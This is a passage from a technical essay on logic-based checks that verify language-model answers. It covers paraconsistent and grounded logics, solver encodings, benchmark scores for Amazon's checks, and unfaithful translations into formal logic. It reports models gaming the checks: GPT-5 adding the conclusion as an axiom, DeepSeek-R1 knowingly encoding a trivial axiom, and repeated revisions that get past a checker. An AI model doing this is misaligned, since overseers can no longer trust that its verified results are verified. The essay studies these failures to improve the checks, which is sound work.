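The loss of modus ponens is a serious problem for a policy check, even when the premises are consistent. In LP and FDE with the material conditional, the premises "the transfer is large" and "if the transfer is large, it needs approval" don't entail "it needs approval". Entailment has to hold under every assignment, including one where "the transfer is large" is both true and false and "it needs approval" is false. If the bank's software stops a transfer only when the premises entail that it needs approval, the rule has no effect.

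### A conditional that supports modus ponens

One repair is to add a separate conditional, "if *p* then *q*", with its own truth table. It takes the value of *q* whenever *p* is designated, and is true otherwise. When *p* has the value "both" and *q* is false, the new conditional is false, so this case is no longer a counterexample to modus ponens.

With this conditional, "not *p*" does not follow from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". If *p* is true and *q* is both true and false, "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*" hold, but "not *p*" doesn't. A bank with the rule "premium customers are verified" could not infer from it that an unverified customer isn't a premium customer. Somebody would have to write a separate rule that unverified customers aren't premium customers.

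Relevance logicians use a conditional that no truth table can define. Its models contain many "worlds" and a relation that links them in threes. This conditional supports modus ponens, and a rule doesn't count as true merely because its "if" part is false. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* reports that Shapiro and Wand argued in 1976 that an implication in a question-answering system should also be a useful rule of inference. But these logics are hard to automate. In 1984 Alasdair Urquhart proved that no procedure can decide which formulas are theorems of R, one of the main relevance logics, even without quantifiers.

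Da Costa's systems also have a conditional that supports modus ponens, and they permit disjunctive syllogism once a user marks *p* as consistent. A bank might mark the amounts from its payment system as consistent, and accept that if two of them contradict each other, every conclusion becomes provable again.

*Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens developed in Belgium, assume that every statement is consistent until the reasoning shows otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five premises: *p*, "not *p*, or *r*", "not *r*, or *s*", "not *s*", and "*s* or *t*". A reasoner might start with the last two and infer *t*. The other premises then lead from *p* to *r* and from *r* to *s*. Since "not *s*" is also a premise, *s* is contradictory, and the reasoner withdraws the inference to *t*. Adaptive logics recover most of classical logic, but a safety check must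 not act on *t* until it has ruled out a later withdrawal.

### The transfer with four values

The premises in the bank's faulty case include a rule that large transfers need approval and a fact that this large transfer needs no approval. Suppose they also include the fact that the customer is verified. The table compares what follows from these premises in classical logic and in the four-valued logic with each of the two conditionals.

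| Claim | Classical logic | Four values, material conditional | Four values, separate conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is verified | claim and opposite | claim only | claim only |
| The transfer is large | claim and opposite | claim only | claim only |
| The transfer needs approval | claim and opposite | opposite only | claim and opposite |
| The transfer is allowed | claim and opposite | neither | neither |

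The four-valued logic no longer approves the unrelated claim "the transfer is allowed", and it still gives the right answer about the customer.

The third row shows a dangerous result of using the material conditional. The rule can't be used to derive that approval is needed, so the faulty entry "no approval is needed" passes and its opposite doesn't. Testing both claims would therefore reveal nothing unusual. In classical logic, both would pass, which would expose the contradiction.

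With the separate conditional, "the transfer needs approval" is both true and false. This value is designated, meaning it counts as true when testing validity, so the claim and its negation both pass. The check must therefore refuse to approve any claim whose negation also follows.

Even that is not enough, because a claim that isn't "both" can still rest entirely on a statement that is. Suppose the bank adds its rule that a transfer is allowed exactly when it needs no approval or has approval, written with separate conditionals, and nothing in the case indicates whether the transfer has approval. "The transfer is allowed" now follows from the faulty entry. Its opposite doesn't follow, because no premise states that approval is missing, so the claim isn't "both". A check using this logic therefore has to trace what each conclusion depends on and refuse to approve any that rests on a disputed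 statement.

A classical check with a consistency test also blocks this transfer and is much simpler, but it can't confirm that the customer is verified. The four-valued logic can still give sound answers about matters unrelated to the contradiction. This helps only a little in a program that makes one decision per request, but it helps more in a system that answers many kinds of question from one large set of premises, where a single bad record would otherwise block every answer.

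### Running it on an ordinary solver

A standard solver can do this kind of reasoning if each statement gets two symbols, one for the information in its favor and one for the information against it:

```
(set-logic QF_UF)
(declare-const large_for Bool)
(declare-const large_against Bool)
(declare-const needs_for Bool)
(declare-const needs_against Bool)
(declare-const allowed_for Bool)
(declare-const allowed_against Bool)
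(assert (=> large_for needs_for))   ; large transfers need approval
(assert large_for)                  ; the transfer is large
(assert needs_against)              ; no approval is needed
(check-sat-assuming ((not needs_for)))      ; unsat: "needs approval" follows
(check-sat-assuming ((not needs_against)))  ; unsat: so does the opposite
(check-sat-assuming ((not allowed_for)))    ; sat: "allowed" does not follow
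```

No contradiction arises inside the solver, because `needs_for` and `needs_against` are separate symbols that can both be true.

A consistency test on these formulas cannot detect contradictions, because all the premises hold when every statement has the value "both". The solver therefore returns "sat" whatever the policy contains. A team that switches to this encoding has to look for contradictions another way, for instance by testing the original formulas classically.

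Even when a logic allows a statement to be both true and false, an integer symbol in a solver has exactly one value. If the premises contain `amount = 1500` and `amount = 150000` as ordinary arithmetic, every claim still passes. To prevent this, the translator has to turn them into separate statements, such as "the message gives the amount as 1,500".

### Asking a language model for evidence on both sides

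*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model as one of the sources of information for Belnap's computer. The paper starts from the fact that language models contain a great deal of knowledge but produce contradictions. When the logical reasoner needs a value for a simple statement such as "Valium is a sedative", it sends the model two separate requests. The first is to verify the statement, and the reply must end in "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". The second is to refute it, and the reply must end in "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". The system makes each request three times and takes the majority answer.

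| | Refuted | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified** | both | true |
| **Cannot verify** | false | neither |

If a request fails or the reply contains none of these phrases, that half of the pair gets a third value, "undefined", so there are nine possible pairs. The system stores and reuses each result, because a proof would make no sense if a statement's value changed halfway through.

The underlying logic, Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, blocks both steps of the explosion argument. Disjunctive syllogism fails, as it does in FDE. Addition fails because an undefined part makes the whole statement undefined, so *p* can be true while "*p* or *q*" has no value.

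Allen and colleagues prove that their proof method is sound and complete. Soundness means that everything it proves follows under every interpretation in which a language model supplies the values of the simple statements. Completeness means that it can prove everything that follows in this sense. The known theorems for Angell's logic carry over because a stored table of the model's answers is one way of assigning values, and any assignment could in principle be the contents of such a table.

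These results concern the reasoning, not the model's answers. They would hold even if the model replied at random, as long as the system stored the replies. Allen and colleagues state this limit clearly, and they also assume that the wording shown to the model faithfully expresses the formula.

Allen and colleagues tested the quality of the answers separately, in May 2025, with six then-current models: larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4. They took 400 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Each question had a proposed answer, and half the answers in each sample were correct. They compared the pair of requests with a single request to label the answer true or false. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

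| Questions | Models | Score, two requests | Share decided | Score, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

The scores for two requests count only the cases that came out as plainly true or false, whereas the single request produced a verdict for nearly all cases, including the hard ones. Any sensible way of setting aside the hardest 40% to 50% of cases should improve the scores somewhat, and the experiment didn't compare the method with a simpler one, such as dropping the cases where repeated answers disagree. The two requests also used about twice as many tokens as the single request and took 2.5 to 3 times as long.

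About 30% of all cases came out as "both". Allen and colleagues attribute this to real contradictions in what the models have learned, but their detailed results suggest that the prompt accounts for much of it. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o produced "both" in 6% of cases when the prompts asked only for a verdict, and in 56% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The longer refutation prompt told the model to argue against the answer, which a capable model can do for almost any answer. With the step-by-step prompts, the GPT models averaged 59% and the Claude models 20%, so a team that treats "both" as a warning would have to adjust its prompts for each model.

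### Finding rules that are consistent but wrong

In a drug safety demonstration from an extended version of the work, Allen and colleagues wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, including some rules they knew to be false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner derived 712 further statements, queried GPT-4o about each one, and found 92 conflicts between the statements and the model's answers. In 25 of these conflicts, a rule implied that an opioid was not addictive. The statement "aspirin is safe for the heart" received the value "neither", which is reasonable because low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others.

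The false rules didn't contradict anything else in the rule set, so a consistency test would not have caught them. Comparing conclusions with an outside source of knowledge is therefore a useful addition. This doesn't strictly require a paraconsistent logic, because a classical program could derive the same 712 statements, put the same questions to the model and list the disagreements without adding the model's answers to its premises. Allen and colleagues leave an experimental comparison with classical reasoning to future work. They also planted errors that any medical reference would correct, so their demonstration shows how the method works but not how often it would find subtler mistakes.

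The approach suits general knowledge better than the facts of a case. A language model can supply facts about Valium, but not whether a particular customer's transfer has approval. Allen and colleagues note that opaque names such as "compound7" also lead to "neither", and most of the symbols in a company's own policy are probably opaque too.

### Whether a safety check should use one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Belnap argued for these logics on the grounds that large stores of information may still contain some contradictions no matter what their owners do to remove them. Even a team that fixes every conflict it finds would want some protection from the ones it hasn't found.

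This argument is persuasive for a system that answers questions. It is less persuasive for a check that approves actions, because a consistency test on each request already prevents a hidden contradiction from producing a false approval.

The most familiar objection is that the inferences are too weak. The separate conditional answers much of this objection but loses the reversed inferences. It also makes rules harder to write correctly, since a translator that defaults to the material conditional will disable the rule without any error message. Language models are trained on far more classical logic than four-valued logic, so this mistake seems likely.

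Paraconsistent logics also have less mature software. Solvers for classical logic have had decades of engineering, while Han (2020) wrote a master's thesis, *Implementing Belnap-Logical Conflation and Implication Operators in Answer Set Programming*, to add two of Belnap's operators to an existing language. The encoding with two symbols per statement largely removes this disadvantage for rules without quantifiers. For their own logic, Allen and colleagues cite a similar translation that doubles the number of symbols but otherwise barely lengthens the formulas.

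Four values may also be too few when several automated checkers report to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* explains that Belnap's scheme assumes a single computer whose sources report plain "true" or "false". If one checker reports "true only" and another reports "both", a program collecting their reports can't record that combination as one of the four values without losing information.

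Lewis's deeper doubt is whether these logics describe how anyone copes with contradictions. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs did no harm because Lewis never used all three at once. On this view, people contain a contradiction by keeping their beliefs in separate fragments and reasoning classically within each. A solver that receives every premise together lacks this separation, but a designer can create it by giving the solver only the rules and facts that bear on the claim. This is simpler than adopting a new logic, and is much like accepting what follows from consistent subsets of the premises. As with Lewis's beliefs, though, a contradiction between fragments can go unnoticed for years.

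The main practical risk of tolerating contradictions is that nobody repairs them. When a classical check refuses every request that involves a faulty rule, customers complain and somebody fixes the rule. A system that works around the fault gives no such signal. Allen and colleagues regard "both" as a legitimate state of knowledge rather than an error to correct. That may be right for a language model's beliefs about medicine, but a bank's approval policy must ultimately give one answer. Anyone who uses a paraconsistent logic in a safety check should therefore log every statement valued "both" as a fault, send it to the owner of the rules, and still run the classical consistency test before any action that moves money.

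## Grounded logics and inconsistent recursive definitions

Paraconsistent logics limit what a contradiction can prove. Grounded logics, which the computer scientist Bryan Ford and colleagues have been developing since 2024, instead prevent contradictions that come from recursive definitions, which define something in terms of itself. A recursive definition can contradict itself, and every claim then passes the check. Definitions nonetheless look safer than other premises because they seem only to introduce names.

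### How a definition can contradict itself

Srikanth and Ford (2026), in *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, give the example of a function that calls itself and never stops:

```
f(x) = f(x) + 1
```

The recursive definition f(x) = f(x) + 1 runs forever as a program. If it is used as a premise about all integers x, it implies f(0) = f(0) + 1, and subtracting f(0) from both sides gives 0 = 1.

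Other recursive definitions that never terminate are consistent. The equation f(x) = f(x) is true of every function, so it places no constraint on f. The equation f(x) = 2·f(x) forces f(x) to be 0, although the program would never return a value. The equation f(x) = 1 − f(x) has no solution in the integers, but f(x) = 0.5 satisfies it in the real numbers.

A language model could easily write a faulty definition of this kind. Suppose a bank's approval limits depend on how many levels an employee is below the top, and the model writes "an employee's level is one more than their manager's":

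```
(declare-sort Employee 0)
(declare-fun manager (Employee) Employee)
(declare-fun level (Employee) Int)
(declare-const chief Employee)
(assert (forall ((x Employee))
  (= (level x) (+ (level (manager x)) 1))))   ; the definition
(assert (= (manager chief) chief))            ; from the staff records
(check-sat)                                   ; unsat
```

The definition has no separate case for the person at the top. If the staff records list the chief executive as their own manager, the chief's level has to be one more than itself. Deleting that record doesn't remove the contradiction if the premises list all the employees. The function `manager` still gives everybody a manager, so in a finite staff, the chain of managers above anyone must eventually repeat a person. If the loop has *k* people, that person's level has to be *k* more than itself.

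The model should have given the chief level 0 and applied the rule only to everyone else. Even then, the contradiction returns if the records list two employees as each other's manager. A consistency test on each request can catch this, but the solver may return "unknown" because the definition contains "for every". It is often simpler to calculate the levels in an ordinary program and give the solver the finished table.

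SMT-LIB's command for recursive functions, `define-fun-rec`, doesn't prevent inconsistent definitions. It means the same as declaring the function and asserting its equation, and the solver doesn't require a proof that the function terminates.

### How proof assistants prevent this

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle normally require such a proof before they let anyone reason with a recursive function's equation. The usual argument is that each call receives a smaller input than the one before, so the calls must come to an end. Lean therefore rejects the faulty definition, but it accepts the same equation as an axiom:

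```
def f (x : Int) : Int := f x + 1    -- rejected: no termination proof

axiom g : Int → Int
axiom g_def : ∀ x, g x = g x + 1    -- accepted, and inconsistent
```

A language model that writes its definitions as axioms, as the models in Kim and colleagues' experiments did with their premises, bypasses the protection.

The termination requirement also inconveniences honest users, because some programs are supposed to run forever, and proof assistants usually require functions that call each other to be defined together. Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, give the example of an embedded system in which a scheduler and several processes, each in its own module, keep passing control to one another. They acknowledge that existing proof assistants can arguably express any practical computation that terminates, so the argument for a new logic is mostly about convenience.

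### Proving that a term has a value

*Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) allows any definition, however circular, but restricts the rules of inference. Some rules apply only after the reasoner has proved that a term has a value. Ford calls this principle *habeas quid*, loosely Latin for "have a thing". Grounded arithmetic, the subject of the paper by Bobrow and colleagues, applies the principle to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

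The extra premise, written "p B", means that the statement p is boolean. It is shorthand for "p or not p". Here are the classical and grounded forms of the rule for refuting a statement by contradiction. The premises are above the line, and "p ⊢ q" means that q is provable assuming p.

```
Classical                    Grounded

p ⊢ q     p ⊢ ¬q             p B     p ⊢ q     p ⊢ ¬q
----------------             ------------------------
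       ¬p                               ¬p
```

In classical logic "p or not p" is always true, so adding the premise would change nothing. In grounded logic it needs a proof.

For numbers, the premise is "a N", which means that a is a natural number and is shorthand for a = a. Grounded arithmetic doesn't take a = a for granted, because a computation that never ends produces no number to compare. This blocks the proof of 0 = 1. The definition of f allows a reasoner to replace f(x) with f(x) + 1 in any statement already proved. A classical reasoner starts from f(x) = f(x), replaces the right-hand side, and gets f(x) = f(x) + 1. A grounded reasoner must first prove f(x) = f(x), which means showing that f(x) is a number. By the definition, that requires showing that f(x) + 1 is a number, which again requires showing that f(x) is a number.

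### Where the Liar derivation stops

The Liar paradox is the statement "this statement is false". It can be written as the definition L ≡ ¬L, where ≡ means that either side may replace the other.

| Step | Classical logic | Grounded logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assume L | permitted | permitted |
| 2. ¬L, by the definition | permitted | permitted |
| 3. ¬L without the assumption, since assuming L led to both L and ¬L | permitted | **stops: needs a proof of L B** |
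| 4. L, by the definition and step 3 | permitted | not reached |
| 5. Any statement at all, from steps 3 and 4 | permitted | not reached |

L B means "L or not L". The reasoner could prove it from L or from ¬L, but under the definition, proving either one requires first proving the other. Only the rule attempted in step 3 could break this circle. L therefore has no value, and nothing else follows from it.

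A policy can accidentally contain a Liar paradox. Suppose a bank writes "we review exactly the transfers we have flagged" and "we flag exactly the transfers we have not reviewed". Staff understand that flagging comes before review. If a language model leaves out the times when translating the policy into logic, a transfer counts as reviewed exactly when it isn't reviewed.

Abandoning the classical assumption that every statement is true or false does not alone make unrestricted definitions safe. Curry's paradox uses the definition C ≡ (C → P), which says "if this statement is true, then P", where P could be "the transfer is allowed". Assuming C gives C → P by the definition, and hence P. The usual rule for "if … then" then yields C → P without the assumption. By the definition, C is therefore true, and so is P. This proof also works in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every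 statement is true or false. Grounded logic blocks it by requiring a proof that C is true or false, written C B, before concluding C → P.

### Contradictory premises still prove everything

Grounded logic does not protect a check whose premises contradict each other. Bobrow and colleagues include this rule, which they label ¬E:

```
p     ¬p
--------
   q
```

It is the ordinary principle of explosion, with no extra premise. Under Ford's equivalent rule, any statement is true if some term is both true and false. Ford points out that consistency is therefore as critical to grounded deduction as to classical logic.

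Grounded logic also leaves modus ponens unchanged, so the bank's faulty transfer still goes through. Adding a habeas quid premise to ¬E wouldn't help, because any proof of p also proves "p or not p".

The protection also depends on how the translator writes a circular rule. As a definition, R ≡ ¬R is harmless. As a premise, "R if and only if not R" is a claim that the statement is true, and it consists of two conditionals:

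- "If R then not R" is shorthand for "not R, or not R", which gives ¬R.
- "If not R then R" is shorthand for "not not R, or R", which gives R.

Every claim now follows in grounded logic, as it does in classical logic. A language model that translates "exactly when" as an ordinary premise, as is usual in SMT-LIB, would lose all the benefit of grounded logic.

Grounded logics are *paracomplete*, which means that a statement can lack a value, whereas paraconsistent logics let a statement and its negation both hold. The two ideas correspond to the values "neither" and "both" in Belnap's four-valued logic, although Ford does not treat the absence of a value as a third value. Ford argues that no logic can combine full consistency, unrestricted recursive definitions and the assumption that every statement is true or false, so each kind of logic has to weaken one of them:

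| Logic | What it weakens | The definition L ≡ ¬L | The premises p and ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | freedom to write recursive definitions | not permitted | everything follows |
| Grounded | the assumption that every statement is true or false | neither L nor ¬L is provable | everything follows |
| Paraconsistent | consistency | in many versions, both L and ¬L hold | not everything follows |

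### The consistency proofs

Ford described the 2024 paper as preliminary and left rigorous analysis for later. Bobrow and colleagues provided that analysis for a small core of grounded arithmetic, whose formulas state only that two terms are equal or unequal. Their proof, in Isabelle/HOL, is more than 35,000 lines long. It treats each term as a program that returns at most one number, and shows that every rule leads from true formulas only to true ones. The core therefore cannot prove the same two terms both equal and unequal.

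The core can also prove every formula that is true in this sense, and it can express any computation. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out this combination for classical systems, but they don't apply to a logic in which statements can lack a value. The consistency theorem covers only what is provable without hypotheses, so it guarantees nothing about the result of a check that adds a policy and the facts of a case as hypotheses.

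Srikanth and Ford used Isabelle/HOL to prove that particular paradoxes have no value. If the Liar reached a value after some number of steps, its negation would have reached one in fewer steps, and so would the Liar itself. Step counts can't decrease forever, so the Liar never reaches a value. The same argument works for the Truthteller, "this statement is true".

The result for Curry's paradox is less convincing. The theorem covers every P, but if P is true, then C → P is true by the logic's rules, and so is C. The formal proof appears to assume that C ≡ C → P holds for all P at once. No single definition can satisfy that, so the theorem may be vacuous, like the benchmark theorems with contradictory hypotheses. The paradox is still harmless. When P is false, C → P can get a value only from C, and the step-counting argument applies again.

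*Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, July 2026) presents machine-checked proofs that a system that includes "for every" is sound and consistent. In this system, a statement about every number is true if the system's own proof search finds a proof for an arbitrary number, and false if it refutes the statement for a particular number. Some general statements have no truth value, even though the system can prove them for each number separately. A statement that a safety property holds for every input could presumably be one of these.

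Three papers followed in August. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines truth for the system's statements within the system itself, which no consistent classical system with arithmetic can do. The system can't certify that its own open-ended searches have definite yes-or-no answers, and *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) studies an extension that addresses this limit. *Fact and Fiction in Grounded Set Theory* (Ford, 2026) develops set theory on the same principle. In this theory, sets whose membership a computation always settles have the usual unions, intersections and complements.

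### Extra proof work and available tools

The habeas quid premises come up often. Proving "if p then q" requires p B, and proving "p if and only if q" requires both p B and q B. Applying a general statement to a particular term requires a proof that the term is a number, and so does induction. When the term is a call to a recursive function, this usually means proving by induction that the function terminates. For example, if a function tests whether n is even by calling itself on n − 1, the reasoner shows that it returns a value for 0 and that it returns one for n + 1 whenever it does for n. After that, ordinary classical reasoning applies. Lean requires the termination proof before it accepts a definition, while here the proof is needed only when somebody uses the function.

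The only application to program verification so far seems to be a master's project at EPFL, the Swiss university where Ford works. In *Grounded Verification of Recursive Trace Systems*, Bürki (2026) modeled a small machine based on the video game Human Resource Machine. The machine has instructions for reading a value, writing a value and jumping to another instruction, and its processor and its input and output devices call one another. Before using a test for safe behavior, Bürki proved first that any run with a limited number of steps produces a finite record of events, and then that the test always returns true or false on such a record. For instance, a program that should copy its input fails the test if it reads 5 and writes 7.

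This separates two easily confused questions, whether a safety test has an answer and what the answer is. But every call in the model lowers the number of steps remaining, so an ordinary proof assistant should accept much the same definitions. The project therefore doesn't show that verification needs unrestricted recursion. Bürki lists verbosity as the main drawback and describes the result as a proof structure, not an automated verifier.

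Software support is at the prototype stage. Kehrli (2025), in *Formalizing Grounded Arithmetic atop Isabelle/Pure*, built grounded arithmetic directly on Isabelle's minimal base logic so that people could write proofs in it. The prototype includes arithmetic functions, pairs and lists. Srikanth and Ford cite it as evidence that the extra premises are easy to prove, but add that nobody has measured the full overhead. The *Grounded Arithmetic* entry in the software catalog of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) lists the laboratory's support for the prototype as active and the center's own support as inactive. No widely used SMT solver seems to implement the grounded rules.

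A team building a check today can get most of the benefit with existing tools. The team can forbid recursive definitions in the solver's input, or accept only those that a proof assistant has shown to terminate, while still testing all the premises for consistency.

### The other meaning of "grounded"

In work on language models, "grounded" usually means that a statement can be traced to a source text. *VeriCoT* uses "ungrounded" in a similar sense, to label an unsupported reasoning step. ("Grounding" can also mean replacing general statements with their instances, which is a separate technique.) A premise can be grounded in the source-text sense but not in Ford's. For example, the bank's circular rules about flagging and review come straight from its policy, but they have no value under Ford's rules.

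Tracing premises to a source helps expose the ones a model invented, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are consistent. The airline's refusal and refund rules conflicted even though both came from sentences in its policy.

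## Measuring a check, and errors that consistent premises can hide

Premises taken straight from a policy can still conflict, so a team needs evidence that its finished check catches conflicts. The most direct way to get that evidence is to plant conflicts in the premises and see whether the check catches them.

### Planting contradictions

The tester starts with a policy and a case that work properly and adds one contradiction at a time. The examples so far suggest five to try:

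- two different daily limits in the rules
- the approval rule and the exception for a customer's own accounts, with a transfer that meets both
- a form field that contradicts what a rule implies
- a customer who denies ever having had an account and later mentions its closure
- two databases that supply opposite facts in the same batch

Each contradiction is worth planting twice, once as formulas and once as ordinary text. The formula version tests how the check interprets the solver's answers. The text version also tests the translation into formulas, which may drop one side of the contradiction before it reaches the solver.

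For each planted case, the tester submits a claim, its negation and an unrelated claim that should never pass. The unrelated claim needs a symbol that occurs in no rule or fact, such as `canary`. Consistent premises can't entail it, because in any situation that satisfies them, `canary` can be switched to false without affecting any premise. So if the solver works correctly, `canary` passes exactly when the premises are inconsistent. Customers can use this to test a purchased check whose code they can't inspect, but the policy must declare and describe the symbol. Otherwise Amazon's service, for example, would probably return NoTranslations, which doesn't show whether the premises are consistent.

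| Test | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted contradiction | Refusal, with a report of faulty premises | The check ignores inconsistency or misreports it | Kinds of conflict that nobody planted |
| Claim and negation | At most one passes | Inconsistent premises, or two translations that differ | Premises that are false but consistent |
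| Unrelated claim | Never passes | Inconsistent premises in this case | Conflicts that appear only with other facts |
| Same case without the contradiction | The correct claim passes | The check refuses too much | Wrong approvals |
| Very short time limit | Refusal | The check treats "unknown" as success | Faults in the premises |

The fourth test is easy to forget. A check that refuses everything gets a perfect result on the other four.

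### What "99% soundness" means

The same problem affects the main published score for Amazon's checks. Bayless and colleagues tested the service on 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. They started from ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions whose answers hold only under stated conditions, and altered some answers to create errors.

| Expected finding | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|
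| Valid | 349 | Original answer with its conditions |
| Invalid | 103 | Claim reversed |
| Satisfiable | 52 | Necessary conditions removed |
| NoTranslations | 14 | Question that the document doesn't answer |
| Impossible | 4 | Contradictory answers merged into one |

The results cover 1,566 decisions, three for each item:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | 163 | 884 |
| Any other answer | 13 | 506 |

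Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.2%, which is 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions:

```
"soundness"                    1 − 13/1566  =  99.2%
approvals that were wrong         13/176    =   7.4%
valid answers approved (recall)  163/1047   =  15.6%
```

This measure is a rate, unlike soundness in logic, and a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%. A checker that approved 2.5% of answers at random would score about 99.2%, because only about 13 of its 519 decisions on answers that weren't valid would be wrong approvals.

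The paper first described its score as the probability that content classified as valid really is valid, but that is the definition of precision, which was 92.6%. An and colleagues dropped this description from the later version and defended the score, arguing that a company running a chatbot wants to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the score favors abstention, and they report recall alongside it. Their argument is reasonable for the company's total exposure, but precision matters more to a customer reading an approved answer, and roughly one approval in 14 was wrong.

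That figure also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. Two thirds of the test answers were. If the service's error rates stayed the same, about 2% of its approvals would be wrong when 90% of the chatbot's answers were valid, and about 14% would be wrong when only half were valid.

### Comparison with model judges

The later version expands the test to 563 items and 1,689 decisions. The verification conference CAV lists it under industrial reports and case studies in *Accepted Papers*. The service again used automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected. The alternatives include language models that judge the answer directly from the document, and LINC, an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic.

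| Method | "Soundness" | Wrong approvals | All approvals | Share wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agreeing | 99.4% | 10 | 179 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4% | 27 | 344 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges agreeing | 98.2% | 30 | 396 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 49 | 671 | 7.3% | 55.0% |
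| LINC | 99.9% | 1 | 76 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

Amazon's checks made far fewer wrong approvals than the judges, mostly because they approved far fewer answers. Their approvals were only slightly more reliable than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted almost four times as many valid answers. The gap was even smaller in the 2025 results, where 7.4% of Amazon's approvals were wrong, compared with 7.9% of those on which three judges agreed. LINC has the best score in the table, but it produced no verdict in 696 decisions.

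The benefit of requiring three translations to agree is also less clear than the headline score suggests. In the 2025 test, the requirement cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 but halved correct approvals, so the share of approvals that were wrong rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. That share fell in the later test.

Amazon's caution is more valuable when a system keeps rewriting an answer until it passes. An and colleagues had a language model revise refused answers up to ten times, using feedback from the method that refused them. Amazon's checks eventually approved answers to one of the 14 questions that the documents don't answer, compared with nine for three agreeing judges and all 14 for a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge. A team whose system retries automatically should therefore measure wrong approvals after the last attempt as well as the first.

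### How many contradictions a test needs

These results provide almost no evidence about contradictory premises. Both versions of the test had only four Impossible items, and all four came from merging contradictory answers. None came from a conflict between two policy rules, like the one in the airline's refund policy. The published scores also only separate Valid from everything else, so they don't show how many of the four the service labeled correctly.

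Suppose it handled all four correctly. Let *p* be the share of all such cases on which it would fail. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     so     p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
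| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A check can therefore pass all four test cases and still have an underlying failure rate of one half. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 cases with no failures, or 473 with one. For larger samples with no failures, 3 divided by the number of cases closely approximates the upper bound on the failure rate.

Running four cases three times each doesn't give twelve independent cases, because a translator that gets a sentence wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Similarly, 299 copies of one conflict that differ only in their amounts don't count as 299 cases. Test cases should also resemble the inputs the check will receive in use, and altered test items may not. An and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanical changes may not capture the mistakes language models make.

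Only the translation into formulas needs hundreds of test cases, because nobody can list its possible errors in advance. Once the formulas are fixed, the check handles each pair of solver answers with ordinary program logic, and a developer can test every combination in an afternoon.

### Translations that are consistent and wrong

Even a check that catches every contradiction can approve a false claim, because a wrong translation is often perfectly consistent. The Olympic medals problem in the study by Kim and colleagues, where GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, is a good example. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise about Tokyo as if it were the conclusion about the last summer Olympics:

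```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal   : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The proof only has to repeat the axiom. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included a remark that this interpretation would make the theorem trivial, but the model used it anyway.

Kim and colleagues looked for three signs of an unfaithful translation, and this case showed none of them:

- **A wrong definite answer.** DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", which was correct.
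- **Proofs of both the conclusion and its negation.** The axioms were consistent, so they couldn't support both.
- **Axioms that changed between translation and proof.** The axiom was wrong from the start, so DeepSeek-R1 had no need to change it.

The language model that judged faithfulness also missed the error. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its wrong answer flagged the case for review, but the judge still accepted the translation.

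Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage worked well for GPT-5 but would have caught almost none of DeepSeek-R1's errors. In the two-stage runs, DeepSeek-R1 gave 111 wrong definite answers across the two datasets but changed the axioms only twice. Kim and colleagues also warn that correct answers may rest on undetected unfaithful translations.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes a test that needs no reference translation. A model translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a match is weaker evidence because both formulas can contain the same error. For example, DeepSeek-R1's axiom would come back as "the United States won the most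 medals in the last Olympics", which would probably produce the same wrong formula. Somebody still has to compare the returned English with the original sentence.

### Model reasoning and solver reasoning on contracts

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures on how often consistent formulas lead to wrong approvals in real documents. The figures are for ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage with a claim, and the label records whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral").

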